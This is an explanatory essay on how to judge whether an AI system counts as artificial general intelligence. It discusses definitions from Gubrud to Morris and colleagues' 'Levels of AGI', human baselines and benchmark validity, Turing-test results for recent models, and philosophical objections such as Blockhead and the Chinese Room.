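# How to judge artificial general intelligence: capabilities, realistic tasks and progress along a path

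## What AGI has meant and where the three criteria come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or correcting spelling. Researchers and companies who use the term disagree about which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, how many tasks make up "most", and whether performance is the right thing to look at.

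The disagreement matters because people attach so much else to the word. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), links it to goals (OpenAI names AGI in its mission statement), to predictions about work and the economy, and to risks, since some researchers treat AGI as the point where extreme dangers begin. Yet two people can agree on everything a system did and still disagree on whether it is AGI because they apply different criteria, as happened again with the claims of September 2026. The paper made several such criteria explicit, and three of them bear directly on how to reach a verdict: judging a system by what it can do and not by how it works, testing it on realistic tasks that people value, and tracking progress along a path instead of waiting for a single endpoint.

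### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-copying factories would let rival states build enormous arsenals within days, and he thought advanced AI could cause much the same instability by automating military production. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

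Just after this definition, Gubrud wrote that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. He cared that they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. Morris and colleagues do not quote these sentences. The comparison with the brain's complexity makes the definition look like one based on inner workings, and they read it partly that way.

The term reached the AI field by a separate route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him and later co-wrote the "Levels of AGI" paper, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring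 Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind paper Legg co-wrote, give 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. Springer published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a 2007 copyright date.

Goertzel avoided the label "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil then used for roughly the same thing, because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new name left that question aside, but in the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel still described the goal as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A few pages later they listed what such a system should have, and every item is an ability: solving problems without restriction to one domain,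 learning from its surroundings and from teachers, and getting better at new kinds of problem with experience. So the book that gave the field its name already contained both ways of judging a machine, by what goes on inside it and by what it can do.

The founders did not claim to have settled the meaning either. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, treated the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions the field had to work out. That position is reasonable for a small research community but works less well once the term is in headlines and company charters. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe the result as an "illusion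 of consensus", in which a familiar term makes people believe they share a goal when they do not. They recommend that researchers stop organising their work around AGI.

### Nine definitions

Morris and colleagues wanted to keep the concept of AGI and make it measurable. They wrote their paper in the autumn of 2023 and published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view. They examined what nine prominent definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, got right and where each failed. From this they derived six principles that they think any good definition should satisfy.

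A machine passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if a person who questions it by text cannot tell it from a human. Morris and colleagues object that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that modern language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text) already pass some versions of it. To meet the philosopher John Searle's 1980 definition of "strong AI", a programmed computer must really be a mind and literally understand. Morris and colleagues find this impractical because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. They read Gubrud's definition as requiring likeness to the brain, and answer that the networks behind language models succeed without learning the way people do.

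Legg and Goertzel defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This definition leaves out robotics, and it leaves open which tasks and which people. In a 2015 book, Murray Shanahan emphasised learning, describing AGI as a system that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of them as a human. Gary Marcus asked for flexibility, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, and proposed five tests, including understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Morris and colleagues like attaching tests to a definition but doubt that this set is complete. Failing some of the five may show that a system is not AGI, but passing all of them would not clearly show that it is.

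OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition applies regardless of how the system works, and it allows performance to be measured in money. But it may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and it seems to require that somebody deploy the system, which law or custom might prevent even where the system could do the job. Mustafa Suleyman proposed a more specific test for "artificial capable intelligence", which is whether a system given $100,000 can make $1,000,000 over several months. This is narrow as a definition, and a machine that pursues only profit brings its own dangers, but Morris and colleagues credit Suleyman with choosing a long, many-step task in the real world. The last of the nine definitions comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued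 in 2023 that generality is the key property and that the best language models already had enough of it.

### Six principles

The principles that Morris and colleagues propose are these:

1. Capabilities, not processes: look at what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism.
2. Generality and performance: require a wide range of tasks and also a standard of skill on them.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones: do not require a robot body, but do require abilities such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.
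4. Potential, not deployment: accept a demonstration that the system can do the work, without waiting for anyone to put it to work.
5. Ecological validity: choose tasks that match real situations and that people value, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. The path, not a single endpoint: define levels along the way instead of one threshold.

The three criteria follow from the nine definitions to different degrees. The focus on capabilities has the most support, since most of the nine concern what a system achieves. Morris and colleagues add that this is easier to measure than thinking and matters more for the system's effects on the world. The call for realistic tasks draws on what they admired in Suleyman's trial and Marcus's five tasks. The idea of a path does not come from the definitions, each of which, as the paper presents them, sets a single threshold. The levels are instead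 modelled on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from no automation to full automation. The six principles are therefore better read as proposals with arguments behind them than as a summary of what people already meant by AGI, and someone can reject one without misunderstanding the term.

This section focuses on the criteria about capabilities, realistic tasks and the path because they directly affect how a system is judged. If only capabilities matter, a finding about how a system reached its answers cannot by itself disqualify it. Ecological validity, the criterion about realistic tasks, favors evidence from something closer to a working day than an exam paper. Treating AGI as a path replaces a yes-or-no answer with a position on a scale. The remaining principles mostly set the scope of the question and have had less influence on how anyone would run a test,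 although the requirement for performance as well as generality matters a good deal in the example below.

Google DeepMind has kept the rule about capabilities. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues divided cognition into ten faculties for testing, and they say their scheme concerns what a system can accomplish and is neutral about how.

### What a test score depends on

Applying any of these criteria requires testing. One kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a team that wants to know how well an AI system writes English might collect 200 essay questions, write a marking scheme, and give every system the same questions.

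A mark of 74 out of 100 means little on its own, so the team also asks people to write the essays and marks their work in the same way. That group's measured performance is the human baseline, and it depends on who is in the group. For example, the system's essays might beat those of 60 in every 100 adults chosen at random, but only 35 in every 100 adults who are fluent in English. If the pass mark is "better than the typical person", the same essays would pass against the first group and fail against the second.

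Morris and colleagues would use the fluent writers, because above their lowest level they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. Overlapping groups of authors at one company thus chose different baselines, so even there "human-level" needs a stated baseline. The choice of baseline also includes which tools people have. Morris and colleagues point out that it may be more informative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace.

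Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the system met the essay questions and model answers during its training, a high mark may reflect memory. If the markers favour long essays, the mark partly measures length. In both cases the score rises without the writing improving. Real benchmarks have this problem too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a long-running debate over whether tests of "language understanding" measure language understanding. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and varying their format, which guards against some of these faults.

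The essay test might measure essay writing very well and still lack ecological validity, if it is a poor guide to how well the system would draft a letter to an angry customer.

### The same chatbots, two verdicts

Better tests do not remove the need to choose a criterion, as the chatbots of 2023 show. GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2 and Claude were all in public use by the middle of that year. According to Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used generality as their criterion and concluded that such systems were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples or none.

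Morris and colleagues considered the same generation of chatbots and agreed that generality is crucial, but they also required performance. To count as "Competent AGI" on their grid of levels, a system must do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. They estimated that the chatbots met this standard for short essays and simple programming but fell short on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI", a level for general systems that equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled person.

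That rating was a judgement by Morris and colleagues. They call their placements approximate and say a firm classification would need a standard benchmark, which they do not supply. A benchmark would still not have ended the disagreement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered breadth enough for AGI, so both sides could have accepted every score, including the poor ones in mathematics, and reached different verdicts.

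Morris and colleagues use their grid to show how far apart definitions of AGI are. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging", those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at about "Competent", and the one in OpenAI's charter at "Exceptional", which means performing at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Someone using Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition and someone using the charter's can therefore both announce AGI for systems that are three levels apart. The difference is easy to miss because even the "Emerging" level is called "Emerging AGI".

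## Judging a system by what it can do

Both sides in the argument over the 2023 chatbots looked at what they could do and ignored how they did it. Morris and colleagues call this judging by capabilities rather than processes. A process here is anything that goes on inside a system as it produces its behaviour, including its computation, its way of learning, and any experience or understanding it may have. Several arguments support this criterion, but they differ in strength, and some support only part of it.

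### Turing's replacement question

The oldest argument for judging a system by what it can do comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that settling it by the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room and answer typed questions from an interrogator in another, who has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

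Turing's imitation game replaces the question of whether a machine can think, which people can dispute indefinitely, with a count of an interrogator's wrong guesses. The obvious objection is that this changes the subject. Turing anticipated part of this objection, acknowledging that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it thinks so differently from a person. He replied that this need not trouble us if a machine wins. He offered the game as a way for a machine to qualify as thinking, and losing it shows very little either way.

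Turing's imitation game is an awkward test of ability because it rewards a machine for seeming human. A machine that instantly multiplies two long numbers gives itself away, so a good player must sometimes hide what it can do. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that whether a machine thinks and what it can do are separate questions. Like him, they judge a machine by its behaviour, but they don't require it to pass for human.

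### Measurement, effects, designs and other people

Morris and colleagues also argue for judging capabilities rather than processes because nobody has an agreed test for consciousness. That is a fair point, but consciousness is only one kind of process. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can sometimes trace how a network computes an answer, and Morris and colleagues accept in a footnote that this work may one day supply process measures relevant to a definition of AGI. Their argument could therefore stop holding if measurement tools improve.

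Capability, like consciousness, is partly hidden, although testers have far better tools for estimating capability than for detecting consciousness. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that inferring ability from a test score requires assumptions about what being capable means. The simplest theory defines ability as the average score. Item response theory, which many school examinations use, treats ability as a hidden quantity that the tester estimates partly from which questions the candidate got right. Under that theory, two models with the same average score can have different estimated abilities.

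A stronger argument for judging a system by what it can do comes from its effects. A program that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer will change lawyers' work whether or not it understands a contract. People care about AGI largely because of its dangers and its effects on jobs, so they have good reason to look at what systems do. But a system's future effects depend on what it will do in situations nobody has tested, and knowing how it works may help predict that. Its inner workings would then matter as evidence, even if AGI didn't require any particular kind. Burnell and colleagues add that a system's behaviour in use depends on its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its abilities. Two systems with the same abilities can have quite different effects if one of them takes more risks.

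Third, requiring brain-like mechanisms would exclude designs that work, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Reading illustrates how to handle differences between people and machines. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly as a string of symbols. Burnell and colleagues ask that a machine comprehend a text at least as well as a person who sees the page, without requiring the machine to see it too.

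This argument works against anyone who requires a copy of the brain, but not against weaker demands, such as that a system should work out its answers instead of finding them in a stored list. The philosopher Ned Block raised this problem with his imaginary machine Blockhead, described in the next section.

A final argument comes from how we judge each other. Turing considered the objection that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks. He answered that the same is true of people, and that we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. We infer a colleague's intelligence from her conversation and work, the argument goes, so we shouldn't ask more of a machine. One reply is that we never judge a colleague on behaviour alone. We already know that she has a human brain and had a childhood, and that knowledge affects what we can conclude from her conversation. The comparison shows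 that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't show that everything else is irrelevant, as the strict form of the capability criterion requires.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, makes the fullest recent case built on these arguments. It concludes that current large language models are AGI by reasonable standards. The four authors, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and look for breadth across domains and depth within them.

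They use what philosophers call inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the hypotheses that could account for the observations and accepting the one that does so best. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their account of how we judge understanding in other people. We do not look inside people's heads to verify it, and "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They want to judge machines the same way. They also argue that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, and that we recognise clear cases, such as a person on one side and a pocket calculator on the other, without an exact threshold.

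Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models already meet the first two tiers. They do not require the third because hardly any human meets it.

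An experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment) released in March 2025 directly tests the lowest tier. Each interrogator, an undergraduate or a paid online participant, held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, then said which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 percent. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 21 percent, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, in 23 percent.

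Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 27 percent of the time. This is a striking result for conversation, but it is little evidence of wider ability. GPT-4o could write essays and working programs and ELIZA could not, yet they scored about the same. Jones and Bergen had told GPT-4.5 and Llama, but not GPT-4o, to play a particular human character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, which reports the study's later journal publication, Jones says that the models match human tone and fallibility "if given the right prompts". The *Nature* argument therefore has to depend mostly on the expert tier.

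Chen and colleagues also answer a string of objections:

- Models state falsehoods with confidence. So do people, who have false memories and cognitive biases, and we still count them as intelligent.
- Models have no body. Neither would an alien that communicated only by radio, and we would call it intelligent if it answered well.
- Models do not set their own goals. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would not need to either.
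- Models have no inner model of the world. To have one, Chen and colleagues reply, is only to be able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed.
- Models need far more data than a child. A chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year.

The reply about bodies is reasonable, and Morris and colleagues also leave out physical tasks. The reply about falsehoods answers anyone who demands perfection, but it does not address how often a model makes mistakes compared with a competent person, which is a question about performance. The chess example is less convincing. How quickly someone learned chess doesn't affect how well they play today, but speed of learning may matter a great deal to general intelligence if that includes picking up unfamiliar tasks, as several definitions of AGI require.

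In each of these replies, Chen and colleagues either turn an inner property into something a system can do, as with the world model, or set it aside as inessential. Readers who already accept the capability criterion will find this natural, but those who doubt it will think Chen and colleagues have assumed the point in dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their conclusion to functionalism, the family of theories that identify mental states by what they do. *Turing cycles* (2026) contains a different complaint, that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. The next section covers the published replies about inner workings.

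### From scores to a verdict

The three tiers make the verdict hard to check, even for a reader who accepts the criterion. Chen and colleagues deny that any exact threshold exists, so nobody can say how many poor results would overturn their conclusion. To reach a verdict that others can reproduce, a tester has to choose the tasks, the comparison group, the percentile of that group that the system must reach, and the share of tasks on which it must do so.

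For each level above the lowest, Morris and colleagues specify which people a system is compared with and what percentile it must reach. They do not provide a list of tasks, because nobody could enumerate everything a general intelligence might do. Instead, they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. They leave open whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill, regardless of its overall score.

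They are not quite consistent about what share of tasks a system must pass. They define a level by performance on "most" cognitive tasks, and say that a system that passes the majority of the benchmark can be assumed to have the corresponding generality. Yet they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100. Many systems could fall between a bare majority and a very high percentage.

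A system's result depends on which adults it is compared with. Suppose a tester assembles 100 cognitive tasks and uses the median as the threshold. The system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on 82 tasks and the median of all adults on 95.

| People compared with | Tasks where the system reaches the median | Verdict if it must pass 80 | Verdict if it must pass 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
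| Adults with the relevant skill | 82 | Pass | Fail |
| All adults | 95 | Pass | Pass |

The two rows differ because of 13 tasks on which the system beats the typical adult but falls short of the typical practitioner. Translating from Portuguese might be one. Most adults cannot do it at all, so a system with almost any competence beats the median adult, but it has to translate well to beat the median among people who know Portuguese. In this example, the choice of population changes whether the system passes if the pass mark is 90, but not if it is 80.

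The score of 82 is also uncertain. If the 100 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool, the system's true share across that pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 89 percent, so the tester cannot be confident that it clears even the lower mark. Real task lists are not random samples, and the score also depends on which tasks the tester includes. Adding 20 tasks would lower the same system's share to 68 percent if it fell short of the skilled median on all of them, or raise it to 85 percent if it reached the median on all of them. If learning a new skill is one of the five tasks on which the system does worse than even the ordinary adult, a tester who treats that task as compulsory will fail the system at any pass mark. A later section compares counting passes with other ways to combine results.

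Comparing a system with skilled adults task by task is also odd because the people change with the task. The system is compared with translators on translation and with accountants on accounts. No single person would come close to the skilled median on 82 varied tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individuals are uneven and still generally intelligent, but their "Competent AGI" has to match a panel of practitioners on most tasks. Chen and colleagues compare systems with individuals instead. Johnson quotes Chen as saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The two positions differ partly because of this choice of comparison, and new test results would not resolve that difference.

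### What it takes to count as able

In the example so far, the system either reaches the median on a task or does not. In practice, the same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the tester must decide what counts as being able to do the task.

How capable a system appears depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer on one try, from capability, which concerns whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that succeeds one time in five therefore has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The paper counts a question as within a model's capability at an even lower success rate, typically between one in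 a thousand and one in a hundred.

If a system succeeds once in ten attempts, whether that counts as ability depends on whether anyone can identify the successful attempt. For a program with a complete set of automatic checks, one success in ten may be all the user needs. For medical advice, it could be worse than useless, because the patient cannot tell which of the ten answers to follow.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what it does reliably by using a ceiling, the share of tasks it solves on at least one attempt, and a floor, the share it solves on every attempt. In one made-up case, a model solves nine out of ten tasks on all four attempts, so the ceiling and floor are both 90 percent. In another, it solves nine out of ten at least once but none on all four attempts, so the ceiling is still 90 percent but the floor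 is zero. Judged only on whether it can do the tasks, the model would get the same score in both cases, although the difference would matter enormously to an employer.

A system's results also depend on prompting, the wording of the instructions it receives. In the Turing-test study, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 36 percent of its games when it was not told to play a character, about half its rate when it was. Jo and Wilson note that standard theories of human testing treat mistakes as random noise that averages out, but a change of phrasing, settings or surrounding context can push a model's results consistently in one direction. A benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, so adding more questions will not necessarily cancel the bias.

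Morris and colleagues give reasons for testing a system with the best prompt anyone can find and for testing it with the prompt an ordinary user would write. Their principle of potential over deployment supports using the best prompt, since it requires only a demonstration that the system can do the work. But they also say that DALL-E 2, an image generator they rate "Expert", may be only "Competent" in practice because most people cannot write the prompts that produce its best work, and they want tests closer to that everyday performance. A tester can report both results. However, a tester cannot safely conclude from a few failures that a system is incapable, because a better prompt may exist. This weakens Morris and colleagues' rule for disproving a claim that a system has reached a level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

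Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures search ability rather than memory if the system can search the internet. They recommend giving the comparison group the same tools, which at least keeps the comparison fair. For the same reason, a system's best result out of ten attempts should not be compared with a person's only attempt.

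### The model or the whole system

These choices raise the question of what is being tested. A model is the trained network, but people normally use it as part of a larger system that includes standing instructions, tools, memory and sometimes other models it can call on. Engineers call the software around the model during a test its harness.

Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the system as a whole, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to isolate the model, and the parts may not be fully separable. Results for the model without its tools would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They note that the human brain has specialised parts too, and intelligence tests measure how people perform with all of them in place.

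They admit that judging the system has a drawback. The intelligence we credit to a model then rises or falls with the harness around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is a practical problem because the harness made a large difference to scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026.

The right test depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a product could take over a job should test it with every tool it would have at work, against people who have their own usual tools. Someone who wants to know which of two models has more general ability should give both the same harness and check that the harness doesn't favor either one. The argument from effects supports the first kind of test, because the whole system acts in the world, not the model alone. Chen and colleagues make their claim about "current LLMs", which doesn't specify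 how much of the system around the models to count.

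## The argument that inner workings matter

People who deny that AGI has arrived often complain that language models produce the right answers in the wrong way. The complaint can mean at least four different things:

- **Experience:** the system feels nothing.
- **Meaning:** the system does not understand what its words are about.
- **Likeness to people:** the system does not reach its answers by the steps a person would use.
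- **General method:** the system looks its answers up, or relies on some other trick, instead of using a procedure that also covers new cases.

Even a simple system can have one of these without the others. A pocket calculator has no experience, understands nothing about numbers and works in binary, unlike a child with a pencil. Yet it has a general method of multiplying any two numbers that fit on its display. A child who has only memorised the times tables up to twelve has experiences and knows what the numbers mean, but cannot work out 13 × 17. Experience and understanding may also occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. So proving that a model feels nothing would not, by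 itself, show anything about its arithmetic.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defended psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He first strengthened the behaviourist view he meant to attack. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and ELIZA had shown how easily people are fooled, so Block dropped the judge. He also considered what a system can do rather than what it happens to do, so that a paralysed person or someone pretending to be stupid would still count as intelligent. The resulting definition treats intelligence in conversation as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. This is close to the capability criterion of Morris and colleagues, but limited to conversation.

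Block then described a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that meets this definition:

1. Take every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the collection is enormous but finite.
2. Keep only the sequences that read as conversations in which every contribution from one side makes sense. A large and clever team does the sorting, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
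3. Store these conversations in the machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
4. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. Block compared the machine with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's moves are brilliant, but we can't use them to judge how well he understands chess.

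Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as we do. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing and leaves the others open. Critics can therefore use the Blockhead example to object that a model lacks a general method, but not to object that it doesn't resemble a person.

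*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, accepts that Blockhead lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that judging intelligence requires examining internal processes. Block had tried to rule out one reply of this kind by extending the machine to a robot. He argued that an intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a series of coarse black-and-white pictures, and that because only finitely many such series are possible in any given time, programmers could in principle list responses to them too.

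### What follows if nobody can build it

Blockhead would need an absurdly large table. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) considers a conversation of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for each word, so there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations. Storing one 100-word reply for each, at roughly 1,300 bits a reply, would take about 10^403 bits, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A hundred words is less than a minute of talk, and doubling the length squares the number of entries. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation was 10^1500 sequences.

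Block accepted that the numbers were prohibitive but replied that the machine only had to be conceivable, not buildable. This is a fair reply to a definition, because anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly is claiming that anything with that capacity would be intelligent, and one imaginable exception refutes that claim. We can also reject a definition without having a better one, as with Block's example of a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive.

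A test, unlike a definition, only has to work for systems that people can actually build. A machine that needs more storage than the universe has atoms will never be built, so wrongly passing it would not make the test less useful in practice. Someone can therefore accept that Block refuted the definition and still test machines by conversation.

A small version of Blockhead could be built, however. A table of 1,000 entries, which any phone can hold, is enough to pass a fixed benchmark of 1,000 published questions. The physical objection rules out a lookup table on open-ended tests, where the tester can ask anything, but not on tests whose questions the system may have had in advance.

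The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the difference in size more precise in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He supposes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of all exchanges up to that length is finite, so a computer using it could in principle pass. Anyone who claims that no computer could ever pass must therefore argue about how the necessary time, memory or program length grows as the conversation gets longer. Blockhead's table grows exponentially, by a factor of 10,000 for each extra word in Choi's example. A program counts as efficient if the time, memory and length it requires grow only polynomially, for instance with the square of the conversation's length.

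Aaronson reports that some critics of Searle go further, arguing that if a compact, efficient program could handle any conversation, the only explanation would be that it contained representations of abstract concepts and some capacity to learn and reason. He finds this argument extremely interesting but will not commit to the idea that efficiency could make one program sentient when another with identical replies is not.

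Block had considered adding efficiency to the definition. He answered that anyone who does so has accepted his view, because a limit on how a system searches for its answers is a condition on its inner workings. He also described a computer that might satisfy the new condition. It calculates the movements of every particle in your body to find out what you would type. He thought it would be calculating trajectories, not thinking. Many readers will be less sure of this than they are about the table, since the simulation works out its reply to each new question instead of looking up one written in advance.

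His point about efficiency is correct, but accepting it changes little for a tester. Physics imposes that condition on every machine anyone can build, so the tester knows without looking inside that no system contains the full table. The tester still doesn't know how much of a particular performance comes from stored answers.

Choi offers a way to draw that line. A system memorises if its description (its program plus its data) has to grow as it covers more cases, and it knows a domain if a description of fixed size covers an unlimited number of them. A multiplication table needs more entries to cover larger numbers, whereas the written procedure for long multiplication stays the same length. By this strict standard, an electronic circuit that correctly adds numbers up to a fixed length doesn't "know" addition, because adding longer numbers requires more hardware. The standard is also a form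 of psychologism, because it distinguishes the circuit from a general procedure for addition even though the two may give identical answers over the circuit's whole range. Their behaviour does differ once the numbers get longer. On Choi's account, a general method is the one kind of inner working that a tester can often investigate from outside, by asking for cases that nobody could have stored.

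### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) asked whether a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale understood the short stories it answered questions about. If a story says that a man stormed out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, a reader infers that he did not eat it. Schank's program could supply such answers too.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the papers coming in contain questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He says he would still not understand a word of Chinese, and since a computer running such a program does only what he does, it would not understand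 either.

The best-known response is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still know no Chinese. That persuades only people who already think that nothing in a person can understand what the person does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. Together the neurons could still produce someone who understood English, so the parts' failure to understand something is weak evidence that the whole fails to understand it.

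Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle replied that the camera would simply send more symbols into the room. Critics of language models have recently raised the same worry about symbols. For instance, the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* contrasts meaning that comes from lived experience with the statistical patterns that models learn from text. Another group of critics suggested a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man operating water pipes and valves in place of the neurons, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything.

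Searle replied more briefly to the argument that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour. He wrote that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do. He would accept every score but reject Chen and colleagues' inference from performance to understanding.

The Chinese Room argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, because Searle grants at the start that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also thought that a machine could think, since brains are machines that do, and denied only that running the right program is enough to make a machine think.

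Unlike Blockhead, the room has a general method, which matters for AGI. An interrogator can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, and, as Choi points out, no finite rulebook could list all the answers. The rulebook has to contain rules of arithmetic that work for numbers its writers never considered. The remaining dispute is about meaning. Choi argues that, wherever there is a standard of correctness, meaning requires only that procedures be arranged to produce correct outputs, but Searle would say that this answers a different question.

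### Performance and competence

Failure, like success, can be a misleading sign of ability. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the ability a person has, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is drunk, tired or distracted makes grammatical mistakes without having lost her knowledge of grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may do worse than a person because it lacks the ability being tested, or because the test imposes some unrelated constraint on it.

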